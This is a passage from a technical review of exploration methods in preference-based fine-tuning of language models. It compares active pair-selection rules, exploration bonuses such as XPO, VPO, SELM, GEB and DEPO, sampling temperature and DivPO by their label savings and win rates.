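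The online methods also needed protection against a sudden collapse. In earlier algorithms of this kind, the win rate rose for a while and then plunged. The policy update raises or lowers a response's probability in proportion to a signal, $p-\tfrac12$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the response beats the other one in its pair. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number ε, the "affirmative nudge":

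$$\text{signal} = p-\tfrac12+\varepsilon$$

If the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of winning, the two signals are +0.2 and −0.2 without the nudge. With ε at 0.05, they are +0.25 and −0.15, so the policy moves towards the winner more strongly than away from the loser. The nudge prevented the collapse and worked better than lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why it works. The nudge might also add slightly to narrowing, because the sampled text contains only top-five tokens, and making that text more likely takes probability from every other token.

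Their KL penalty also differs from the usual one because it keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent parameters, so the reference changes as the policy does. Several guarantees for passive exploration depend on a fixed lower limit on each response's probability, and that limit doesn't apply when the reference changes.

#### How much of the gain came from selection

Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 prompts kept out of training, that the simulated evaluator prefers the trained policy's response to the initial model's.

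This tenfold saving comes from both online updating and pair selection. Periodic and online RLHF, neither of which selects pairs by uncertainty, both did much better than offline RLHF, and information-directed exploration did better still. Asghari and colleagues plot a curve for each algorithm, but they calculate a label saving only for the full method against offline RLHF.

Comparing online RLHF with information-directed exploration is the best test of pair selection, because the two train in nearly the same way. But the policy trains on the labelled pair as well as on others, so selection also changes the policy's training data. Some of the benefit may come from the policy learning from two clearly different responses.

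The gain from online updating also has several possible causes. Online RLHF collects labels on the current policy's responses, but it also trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, while offline RLHF trains it on random pairs. Choosing better training pairs could raise the win rate even if the new labels added no information about the evaluator.

The simulated evaluator both supplied the training labels and judged the final policies. It is far larger than the model in training, so its preferences are hard to imitate, but the experiment doesn't show that the same saving would occur with people.

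#### The 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only a million labels to match offline RLHF with a billion. That is an extrapolation, since none of their runs used more than 200,000 labels. They fitted the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels with the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Under this formula, the saving grows as a power of the number of labels. To rise from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

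The curve also assumes that the win rate keeps approaching 100%. Every method's win rate appeared to level off in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers. They attribute this to the reward model's limited capacity.

#### The most and least informative pairs

One prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from foods like lettuce and cucumber is positive or negative. Among the 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." Labelling the first pair could at most reveal a preference about wording, while labelling the second would show which reading of the comment the evaluator accepts.

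Another prompt is a question about the main reason for a US government order on gold. The responses in the lowest-variance pair are two almost identical sentences. In the highest-variance pair, both responses reach the same conclusion, but one supports it by listing background points and the other by quoting the article. Counting distinct final answers would not have shown this difference.

Asghari and colleagues chose these examples before the ensemble had trained on any labels. At that stage, the variance mostly reflects how differently the language model represents the two responses. The variance changes as labels arrive, and once the reward model has learned how evaluators treat "Neutral" as an answer to this kind of question, similar pairs become a lower priority.

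### Other selection rules and their savings

Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed and trained only the reward model. For each prompt, they sampled 100 responses from Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and used an ensemble of ten networks to select a pair. Choosing the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most worked very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. That method picks a network at random and takes the response it scores highest, then repeats this with other networks until it gets a different response. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000.

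The likely reason is that the variance rule also selects responses for labelling that are already known to be poor. A developer may be unsure which of two bad answers is worse, but finding out does little to improve the policy. Asghari and colleagues still got good results with the variance rule, perhaps because their policy improved during training and wrote fewer bad responses.

#### Active preference optimization

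Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, select the prompt as well as the pair. Their method, APO, looks for the most uncertain score gap. If $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the features of the two responses and $H$ is the Fisher information from earlier labels plus a small constant, the uncertainty is

$$u(y,y')=\sqrt{(\phi-\phi')^{\top}H^{-1}(\phi-\phi')}$$

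In the earlier example with two features, the river and the thief differ only in whether the image is an object, and the river and the loom differ only in whether the image is something people make by hand. Suppose the information from previous labels is 25 for the first feature's weight and 1 for the second's. The uncertainty is then 0.2 for the river and the thief and 1 for the river and the loom, so the method selects the river and the loom to be labelled.

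Das and colleagues prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, one prompt out of 10,000 depends on a feature that can't be learned from the others. With labels for 100 randomly chosen prompts, there is at least a 98% chance that the reward model ranks the responses to that prompt incorrectly. They measure failure by the error on the worst prompt, so random choice could still do well on average.

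A small experiment tested APO by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the evaluator. A reward model trained on 5% of the available pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with 10% of the pairs, chosen by APO, beat one trained with the random 40% in 60% of comparisons. APO selected pairs from an existing dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how it would perform as a policy's outputs converge.

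#### ActiveDPO

In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) use a similar formula for DPO but replace the features with the gradient of the policy's implicit score, so the choice of pairs depends on the model being trained. To test whether this matters, they fine-tuned two versions of Gemma on different data and then trained both on the same three sets of preferences. The set that worked best for one version worked worst for the other.

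In each round, the latest policy generates three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, and ActiveDPO selects 50. Labels for the 50 most uncertain pairs could all provide nearly the same information, so the method updates its uncertainty estimates after selecting each pair. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* addresses the same problem by adding a term that favours a varied set of prompts.

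With equal numbers of labels, ActiveDPO generally produced policies with higher average rewards than random selection, APO or an older heuristic method did. Lin and colleagues don't report how many labels it saves. The advantage over APO is hard to interpret because their version of APO didn't generate new responses from the updated policy. A reward model provided the labels and measured the results.

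#### Asking only when uncertain

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, request a label only if the model's uncertainty about a pair exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the model trains on its own prediction. This method, ADPO, matched ordinary DPO with about half the labels. It is particularly risky for underrated responses, because a model that is confidently wrong about a pair will train on its mistake without an evaluator ever seeing the pair.

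| Method | Reported label saving | What the policy was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | About 10-fold | Stayed fixed while the reward model learned |
| APO | 5% of pairs beat a random 40% | Didn't generate the pairs during selection |
| ActiveDPO | None stated, but higher reward with equal labels | Wrote new responses each round |
| ADPO | About half | Learned partly from its own predictions |
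| Information-directed exploration | More than 10-fold, including online updating | Changed after every 64 labels |

These savings aren't directly comparable, because each experiment measured them against a different baseline.

### Informative pairs and good training pairs

A pair can be informative about the evaluator but poor training data for a policy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested nine selection rules on responses from 30 open models, with a large language model as the judge. They trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model on each resulting dataset. The table lists the improvement over the starting model for four of the rules, on scales where a perfect score is 1.

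| Selection rule | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large Qwen model over a small one, without labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Labelling the most uncertain pairs produced a worse policy than labelling random pairs. It may have produced a slightly better reward model, but the difference is just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues consider significant. Pairing a large model with a small one produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model.

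DeltaUCB, which chooses pairs with the largest plausible gap in quality between the two responses, worked well for both purposes. It uses optimistic estimates of the gap, so it favours both uncertainty and large differences in quality. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of its pairs outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random ones. The reward model needed more, about 40,000 pairs, to match the results of training on the original dataset.

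*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite, labelling pairs with small reward differences because they are the most ambiguous. The steepness factor in the Fisher information supports this if the two responses have different features and earlier labels haven't already shown that they are tied. But a noisy judge also mislabels close pairs most often.

#### When random choice was just as good

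The clearest negative result comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO and found that active selection did not consistently raise the win rate. It also made each cycle of selection and updating take about 20 times as long as with random pairs. They suggest that the policy's own samples already vary enough to make random pairs useful.

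Active selection did prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, a few runs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one of the judges. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, which chooses the prompts on which the policy's responses are most random, then the pairs with the largest gap between the policy's own implicit scores. Lin and colleagues found that a rule of this type deteriorates in later rounds, because the pairs with large predicted gaps are increasingly ones the model already ranks correctly. Oh and colleagues' negative result is therefore little evidence against using ensemble disagreement, but it does show that developers should run a random baseline before adopting a more complicated method.

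### When disagreement is a poor guide

An ensemble can reveal a gap in knowledge only where its members' predictions differ. All 100 networks in Asghari and colleagues' method take the same features as input. If those features are nearly identical for a river response and a loom response, every network predicts a near-tie, and the method never selects the pair for labelling.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes an ensemble whose members can vary more. Each member is a full copy of the language model with a new final layer, and training adjusts the whole copy on its own random selection of comparisons. Because the members still share their pretraining, they probably also share some of the errors that *Helping or Herding?* traced to it.

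Confident errors are especially hard to find. When the networks differ only slightly, the variance of their predictions is roughly $\sigma'(\Delta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$, where Δ is the score gap. If they all score the loom about three points below the river, the pair needs about 31 times as much variance in the score gap as an evenly matched pair to get the same priority. If pairs were ranked by mutual information instead, it would need only 5.5 times as much. An underrated response can therefore go unlabelled even when the policy produces it.

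#### Checking the ensemble

Predicting single labels well doesn't prove that an ensemble's uncertainty is meaningful. Suppose half the networks give the river a 90% chance of beating the loom and half give it 10%. Their average prediction is 50%, the same as that of a single model that gives each response an even chance. But the ensemble predicts that two independent labels on this pair will agree 82% of the time, while the other model predicts 50%. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested their ensemble on joint predictions like this. It was no better than a single reward model at predicting individual labels, but much better at predicting several together.

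A developer should also have some randomly chosen pairs labelled. Those labels can show whether the ensemble is wrong on pairs where its members agree, which the labels on selected pairs would rarely reveal. The selected pairs are unusually difficult for the reward model, so its accuracy on them underestimates its accuracy on ordinary pairs.

High disagreement can have an uninteresting cause, such as response length. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that prompts with high disagreement may produce longer responses, and proposes comparing prompts selected for high disagreement with others that have similar initial scores. If both sets train the policy equally well, the benefit came from choosing difficult examples rather than from the disagreement.

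#### When evaluators disagree with one another

Some pairs stay unpredictable because people have different tastes. If evaluators split evenly between the river and the loom, a well-calibrated ensemble eventually learns this and the method stops choosing the pair, whereas a rule based only on how close predictions are to 50% would keep choosing it.

Experiments on classification support this distinction when the uncertainty estimates are accurate. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) used images whose true label probabilities were known, and found that selecting by the model's actual ignorance needed 47.8% fewer labels than selecting by overall unpredictability. But when *probly* (2026) used estimated uncertainty, selecting by overall unpredictability consistently worked better. This may be because it directs labels towards the boundaries between classes, which an imperfect estimate of ignorance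 may miss. Neither result comes from preference data, so the best rule for language models could differ.

Evaluators disagree often enough to matter. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulated evaluator gave a pair the same label twice only about 62% of the time, which they interpret mainly as differences between people. At that rate, even a perfect reward model couldn't predict more than about 75% of single labels. With few labels per pair, ensemble members can also fit different random variation in the data and appear to disagree about something that more labels won't settle.

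Some ensembles are designed to represent differences between people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits several reward models so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of people who do. Disagreement within such an ensemble therefore predicts disagreement among people. Using it to select pairs would send the most controversial questions for labelling, even if the developer already knew how people divide on them.

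If repeated labels show that each labeller is consistent but that labellers disagree with each other, recording who gave each label is more useful than collecting more anonymous labels. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes methods that choose the labeller and the pair together, since a label's value can depend on the labeller's expertise.

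### Responses that selection cannot reach

Selecting pairs makes a rare response more likely to be labelled when the policy writes one. In the earlier example, a narrowed policy writes response C with a probability of 0.1%. With random pairs, getting 100 comparisons of C with another response takes about 50,000 labels. If the policy writes 16 responses per prompt and the ensemble always selects a pair containing C when C is among them, it takes about 6,300.

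However, the policy still has to generate about 100,000 responses with either method, because selection doesn't make C any more likely. For rare responses, choosing from 16 samples can reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of eight. If C had a probability of one in a million, it would appear about three times in 200,000 prompts with 16 responses each.

Top-5 sampling can exclude a response. If writing about a loom requires a token that the policy ranks sixth or lower at some point, the probability of that response is zero, and drawing more samples won't produce it. Sampling from more tokens would remove this cutoff but would also produce more poor responses.

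The optimal-design sampler of Kim and colleagues has a similar limit, because it can only distribute labels among candidates that already exist.

Adding outside responses to the pool gives a selection rule more to choose from. Melikidze and colleagues drew their candidates from 30 other models, so they could select responses that their starting model would rarely have written. If that pool includes responses about looms and the ensemble's estimates for them are uncertain, evaluators will see responses about looms even after the policy has stopped producing them.

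## Training the model to produce unfamiliar responses

Choosing pairs well can't produce feedback on a response that the policy never writes. A developer can get such responses judged by sampling more randomly from the policy, or by training the policy to write them. The training methods mostly rely on optimism under uncertainty, which means treating a response of uncertain quality as if it might be good, so that the policy writes it and an evaluator judges it.

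### Raising the temperature

Sampling temperature is the simplest thing to change. A language model writes one token at a time. If it gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the probability becomes, in the standard formula that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives,

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and higher values bring the probabilities closer together.

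Temperature is applied to each token separately, so it varies wording more easily than content. In a sentence that compares time to a river, many positions have several suitable words, and a little extra randomness changes some of them. But the choice of image may depend on a single token, where "river" has nearly all the probability, and once the policy has written "river", the rest of the sentence follows from it.

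A temperature high enough to frequently change the image would ruin the rest of the text. Suppose the image token is "river" with probability 98%, "thief" with 1.9% and "loom" with 0.1%. At an ordinary position, suppose the one word that fits has a probability of 99.9%, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally.

| Temperature | Chance of the loom | Chance of an unsuitable token at each ordinary position |
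|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 18% |
| 2.0 | 2.7% | 76% |

Experiments show a similar trade-off. *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning* (2024) asked GPT-4o-mini to propose rules, written as Python functions, that could explain a set of examples. Raising the temperature made the rules more varied only up to 1.0. At 1.67 and 2.0, many responses contained no usable function. Excluding the least likely tokens fixed this but removed the extra variety. On trivia questions, *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) found that at higher temperatures, answers overlapped less in wording but were also less accurate.

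Vocabulary responds more reliably to temperature. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compared English and Czech texts that models wrote at temperatures of 0 and 1, and found that vocabulary was at least as varied at 1 in all but one case. Changing how the model reasons can also increase diversity without raising the temperature. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), sampling in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1.0 produced about as much diversity as sampling in English at 2.0.

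A moderate increase in sampling temperature can help a developer who keeps only the best of many samples, as Meta did with Llama 2. But raising the temperature makes all unlikely tokens more likely, whether or not evaluators have already judged the responses they lead to.

### How an exploration bonus works

An optimistic learner acts on the most favourable view that the data still allow. Xie and colleagues explain that if this view is right, the learner gets a good response, and if it's wrong, the new label helps correct it.

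Calculating the uncertainty of every possible response is impractical for a language model. Three methods published in May 2024 avoid this by adding a bonus to the DPO loss: XPO, from Xie and colleagues; VPO, from Cen and colleagues; and SELM, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. In XPO, one response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy. After $t$ comparisons, the next policy minimises

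$$-\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-)}\right)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i)$$

- The sum containing σ is the ordinary DPO loss, with $y_i^+$ as the winner and $y_i^-$ as the loser.
- The sum multiplied by α is the exploration term. Minimising it makes the reference policy's responses less likely, which leaves more probability for others.
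- The number α sets the strength of exploration. At zero, the method is ordinary online DPO, except that one response in each pair still comes from the reference policy.

Suppose the exploration term reduces the river's share of responses from 98% to 90%, and the other images share the difference in proportion to their current probabilities. The thief then rises from 1.9% to 9.5% and the loom from 0.1% to 0.5%, so evaluators see five times as many looms. If many comparisons have already shown that people prefer the river, the DPO loss counteracts the change. The exploration term therefore has the most influence where the comparisons don't determine the scores.

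This is a form of optimism because, among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, the bonus favours the one that implies the highest achievable value of the KL-penalised objective. In DPO, that value equals a response's score minus $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is constant across responses to a prompt. If the scores of the reference policy's responses stay fixed, lowering their probabilities therefore raises the implied value.

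Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs depends on coverability, which measures how well the best possible sampling distribution covers every policy under consideration. The reference policy can have poor coverage. In their two-response example, where passive exploration can fail for an exponentially long time, coverability is at most 2.

SELM uses nearly the same bonus but resets the reference policy each round. VPO lets the developer choose which distribution's responses become less likely. Both papers trained the same 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback prompts, with PairRM as the evaluator. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

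| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 20.5% | 22.1% | 22.2% |
| SELM | 20.5% | 21.8% | 24.3% |
| VPO | 22.5% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

SELM beat DPO only in the third round, and VPO beat DPO only in the first. With Llama 3, SELM finished at 34.7%, while DPO's best result was 33.9%. These tests are weak evidence that a bonus helps, though in direct comparisons the Zephyr model trained with SELM also beat one trained with DPO on twice as much data.

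### Whether the bonus changes anything

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind these methods is flawed. The usual derivation begins by favouring reward models that make a high value achievable:

$$B(r)=\max_{\pi}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}$$

They prove that adding this bonus to the reward model's training objective leaves the set of resulting policies unchanged. The proof replaces the score with the policy's implicit score, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The average of that score under the policy is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so the penalty cancels it and $B$ is zero for every policy.

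With some related penalties, the bonus does have an effect, but it favours responses that the reference model already writes. One such penalty is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. The bonus then becomes, apart from constants, the reference policy's average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is largest when the two policies are identical. Li and colleagues tested the unmodified bonus with two such penalties on two models, and it lowered the win rate in three of the four cases.

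#### Fixing the additive constant

The KL result depends on the overall level of the scores, which comparisons can't determine. Adding a constant $c$ to every score adds $c$ to $B$. The implicit score in Li and colleagues' proof sets this constant so that $B$ is always zero.

In VPO, Cen and colleagues instead require the scores to average zero under a fixed calibration distribution, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. The same bonus then equals

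$$B=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

This varies with the policy, so the proof that the bonus has no effect doesn't apply. SELM avoids the problem in a similar way, by subtracting the average score of the reference policy's responses.

Fixing the constant so that the scores average zero under the reference policy also changes the result for penalties related to KL. The reference policy then has a value of zero, because its average score and its penalty are both zero. The best achievable value is therefore at least zero, and it is higher only if the optimal policy departs from the reference. This means the bonus rewards departure under any of these penalties, though the simple logarithmic formula is specific to KL.

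Li and colleagues accept that the losses XPO and SELM actually use encourage exploration. They still object that VPO's practical version replaces the calibration distribution with rejected responses, whose scores needn't average zero. A developer could shift the scores so that they do, but rejected responses change as data arrive, and VPO's guarantee assumes a distribution fixed in advance. The substitution therefore weakens the guarantee without making the bonus ineffective.

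#### Which way the bonus pushes

Fixing the constant leaves another problem, because the bonus rewards any departure from the reference policy, even one that makes rare responses rarer. Suppose the reference policy writes about rivers 90% of the time and looms 10%, β is 1, and the reference policy also serves as the calibration distribution. A policy that writes about looms half the time earns a bonus of 0.37, and so does one that writes about them 0.1% of the time.

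In this simple model, the gradient of the bonus raises a response's score if the response is more likely under the policy than under the calibration distribution, and lowers it otherwise. If the policy has already stopped producing the loom, the bonus lowers its score further. Zhang and colleagues similarly show that SELM's bonus reduces the probability of responses with low implicit scores. They present this as an advantage, but underrated responses also have low implicit scores, so the bonus makes them less likely too.

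A search over all policies could still find the loom, because raising its score by 2.2 points gives a bonus of 0.37, while lowering it by the same amount gives only 0.13. Gradient-based training may not find it. Xie and colleagues note that their exploration term makes the objective non-convex, and expect the objective to become harder to optimise as β falls. Calibrating only on responses that the policy overproduces would avoid the downward push, but the upward push on a rare response would be small because it is proportional to the response's current probability.

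### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues' alternative, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), uses a function that grows as the policy's probability for a response falls. With a KL penalty, their three versions use $-\pi(y)$, $1/\pi(y)$ and $\text{arctanh}(1-\pi(y))$, averaged over the reference policy's responses. In practice, they apply the bonus only to rejected responses so that it doesn't make preferred ones less likely.

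Two models were trained for three rounds, with a reward model as the simulated evaluator. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's.

| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

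GEB beat DPO by 1.2 to 2.6 points, while each of the older bonuses did worse than DPO, or barely better, on one of the models. Li and colleagues picked the best bonus strength from several candidates, which may account for some of GEB's lead. GEB's responses were less likely under the reference model, as intended, but hardly more varied in wording. With DPO, 84.2% of four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 84.2% to 84.5% with GEB.

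The gains were larger when good responses were rare. Li and colleagues took about 17,000 maths problems, removed 5,000 that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts, and trained on the rest, using a program to check the answers. On three maths tests, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts was 56.9% after DPO and 61.9% to 62.8% after GEB. In a simulation with 1,000 actions, where the best one was rare at the start, all three versions of GEB found the best action, while DPO settled on a worse one.

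### Large score gaps and SE-POPO

XPO's guarantee avoids the factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ that can arise with passive exploration, but it contains a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the scores. For a range of 5 points, this factor is about 22,000. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces it to comparisons with a weak opponent.

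Suppose two new responses score 8 and 10 points above a typical response from the reference policy. Against that typical response, the first loses about once in 3,000 comparisons and the second about once in 22,000, so a developer would need thousands of labels to tell which new response is better. If the two are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, and a few dozen labels would be enough.

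Their method, SE-POPO, makes two changes:

1. Its bonus is the policy's predicted chance of beating an opponent, instead of a predicted score. This chance can't exceed 1, however large the scores become.
2. Training runs in several intervals. The opponent stays fixed during an interval, and the policy from the end of that interval becomes the next opponent.

The proof shows why a strong opponent matters. If a response scores at most 1 point above its opponent, its shortfall in score from the best response is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate, so the factor is linear in $R_{\max}$ instead of exponential. As the opponents improve, more comparisons meet this condition, and the total number of labels required grows only polynomially in $R_{\max}$. Xie and colleagues had left open whether any method could achieve this.

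The two papers disagree about where the second response should come from. Xie and colleagues warn that sampling both responses from the current policy can fail when β is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage. Chen and colleagues reply that a fixed, weak opponent produces predictable labels. SE-POPO's changing opponent keeps the comparisons close, but that opponent may also have stopped writing about looms.

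### Estimating uncertainty from past comparisons

The bonuses described so far don't check how many similar responses evaluators have already judged. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose a method, DEPO, that estimates uncertainty from the comparisons themselves. It represents each response by 512 features, which it calculates from the hidden states of a frozen language model. It then estimates the uncertainty about the score gap between two responses with nearly the same formula that APO uses to choose pairs for labelling, so the value is large if past pairs seldom differed in the way this pair does. But DEPO puts this uncertainty in the training objective. Along with the usual DPO term, the policy maximises

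$$\alpha\sum_{s}\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'_s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'_s)}+b_s\right)$$

where the sum runs over all past comparisons, $y'_s$ is one of the two responses in comparison $s$, and $b_s$ is the uncertainty about that pair.

This term raises the probability of responses from past comparisons, whereas XPO's lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses. The uncertainty $b_s$ doesn't depend on the policy during an update, so it affects the update only by changing the slope of the logistic curve. For a response with an implicit score of −2, an uncertainty of 2 increases the slope from 0.105 to 0.25, which more than doubles the upward push on the response's probability. For a response with an implicit score of 0, the same uncertainty weakens the push. The bonus therefore most helps responses that have low implicit scores based on little evidence. It could raise the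 probability of an underrated loom, but only if an evaluator has already seen at least one.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for three rounds with each method. POPO uses SE-POPO's bonus but not its schedule of changing opponents. The "spread" column shows the estimated number of feature directions in which the compared pairs varied, as a share of the maximum.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate with the training evaluator | Spread of comparisons |
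|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1% | 72.5% | 0.73 |
| XPO | 38.2% | 72.9% | 0.75 |
| POPO | 40.1% | 73.2% | 0.77 |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 74.1% | 0.81 |

The last column shows that the bonuses made the comparisons modestly more varied. This measurement is valuable because most experiments on exploration report only quality. DEPO also did best on a set of programming problems, where it solved 62.5% of the easy ones, compared with 57.6% for DPO.

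In another test, DEPO's average reward after three rounds was 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy, and −2.63 when one came from the previous policy and the other from the reference policy. This supports Chen and colleagues' concern about weak opponents. It doesn't show which pairing provided more evidence about rare responses, because Zhang and colleagues measured only quality.

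### What exploration costs

Exploration uses labels on responses that often turn out to be poor. In a simulation with ten possible responses, Cen and colleagues found that VPO performed slightly worse than a method without an exploration bonus for the first 100 rounds, then overtook it. When they trained a model to write summaries, its win rate fluctuated more with VPO than with online DPO, and a stronger bonus made the fluctuations larger.

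A temporary decline in scores can have causes other than exploration. In the DEPO experiment, scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell in the second round for all the methods. Zhang and colleagues suggest that exploration caused the dip, but the score for DPO, which has no exploration bonus, fell by 2.1 points, while DEPO's fell by only 0.6.

The strength of the bonus, α, needs careful tuning. Doubling DEPO's α from its default lowered the win rate from 74.1% to 72.4%, about the same as DPO's. SELM behaved almost exactly like DPO when α was very small and became less effective when α was large.

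Low probability under the reference policy is also a poor indicator of quality, because garbled text and good, unusual metaphors are both unlikely. DPO already tends to lower the probability of the reference policy's responses, and a bonus that lowers it further doesn't ensure that the replacements are sensible. Before sending unfamiliar responses to evaluators, a developer should read a sample to check that they are coherent and differ in substance.

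Optimistic exploration depends on the evaluator correcting scores that are too high, which is harder when the evaluator is a model. PairRM, which labelled the data for SELM, has only 0.4 billion parameters. Exploration produces unfamiliar responses, on which reward models are least reliable. If the evaluator overrates one of these responses, its label confirms the optimistic score. Measuring success with the same model would hide the error, so an independent check, such as human judgments of a sample, is especially important.

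Training can also end before evaluators have judged the latest unfamiliar responses, which leaves some scores too high. XPO's final step selects the best policy from all the rounds, possibly using validation data. When no new labels will arrive, Cen and colleagues reverse the sign of VPO's bonus so that it discourages responses whose value is uncertain. On multiple-choice science questions, ordinary DPO got worse after about 1,000 training steps, while this pessimistic version maintained its accuracy. Because responses from the last round may never be judged, a developer could use the bonus to explore in early rounds and remove or reverse it in the last.

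### Rewarding diversity directly

A developer who wants varied outputs can also reward variety itself. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change how DPO's training pairs are chosen. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. Sample many responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Set aside the responses with scores near the top and those with scores near the bottom.
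3. Choose the most unusual response from the top group as the winner, and the most typical from the bottom group as the loser.
4. Train on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

A response can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because it contains rare words, or because another language model judges it to be different. The size of the two groups controls the trade-off between unusualness and quality. If each group contains only one response, the method is the same as training on the best and worst responses.

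The aim is to give all good responses similar probabilities, but the standard objective preserves the reference policy's imbalance between equally good responses. When Lanchantin and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to invent random people, it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time, and changing the temperature sharply reduced quality. DivPO made the names, cities and occupations up to 45.6% more diverse than online DPO, and quality was also better in that comparison. On a story-writing task, it increased diversity by up to 74.6%. Online DPO narrowed the outputs more than offline DPO, as one would expect if each round trains on the previous round's less varied responses.

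These gains are much larger than the changes in wording that Li and colleagues measured with GEB, but the two methods have different goals. An exploration bonus is useful only until there are enough labels to determine a response's value, after which the policy's outputs may narrow again. DivPO keeps the policy producing good alternatives permanently, even when more labels on them would not improve the reward model.

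DivPO also relies on the current scores to decide which responses are good. If the reward model slightly underrates the loom, the loom may still fall into the top group and win because it's unusual. If the model badly underrates it, the loom would fall into the bottom group and could never win, although its rarity would usually keep it from being chosen as the loser. Correcting its score would still require an evaluator to compare it with another response.

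## Keeping a training signal when a program scores the answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, so the developer doesn't need comparisons to learn this standard. Narrowing still causes a problem because the most common training method uses only differences among a policy's answers to the same prompt.

### How GRPO scores a group

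Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt, often eight or 16. Each answer's advantage is its score $R_i$ relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

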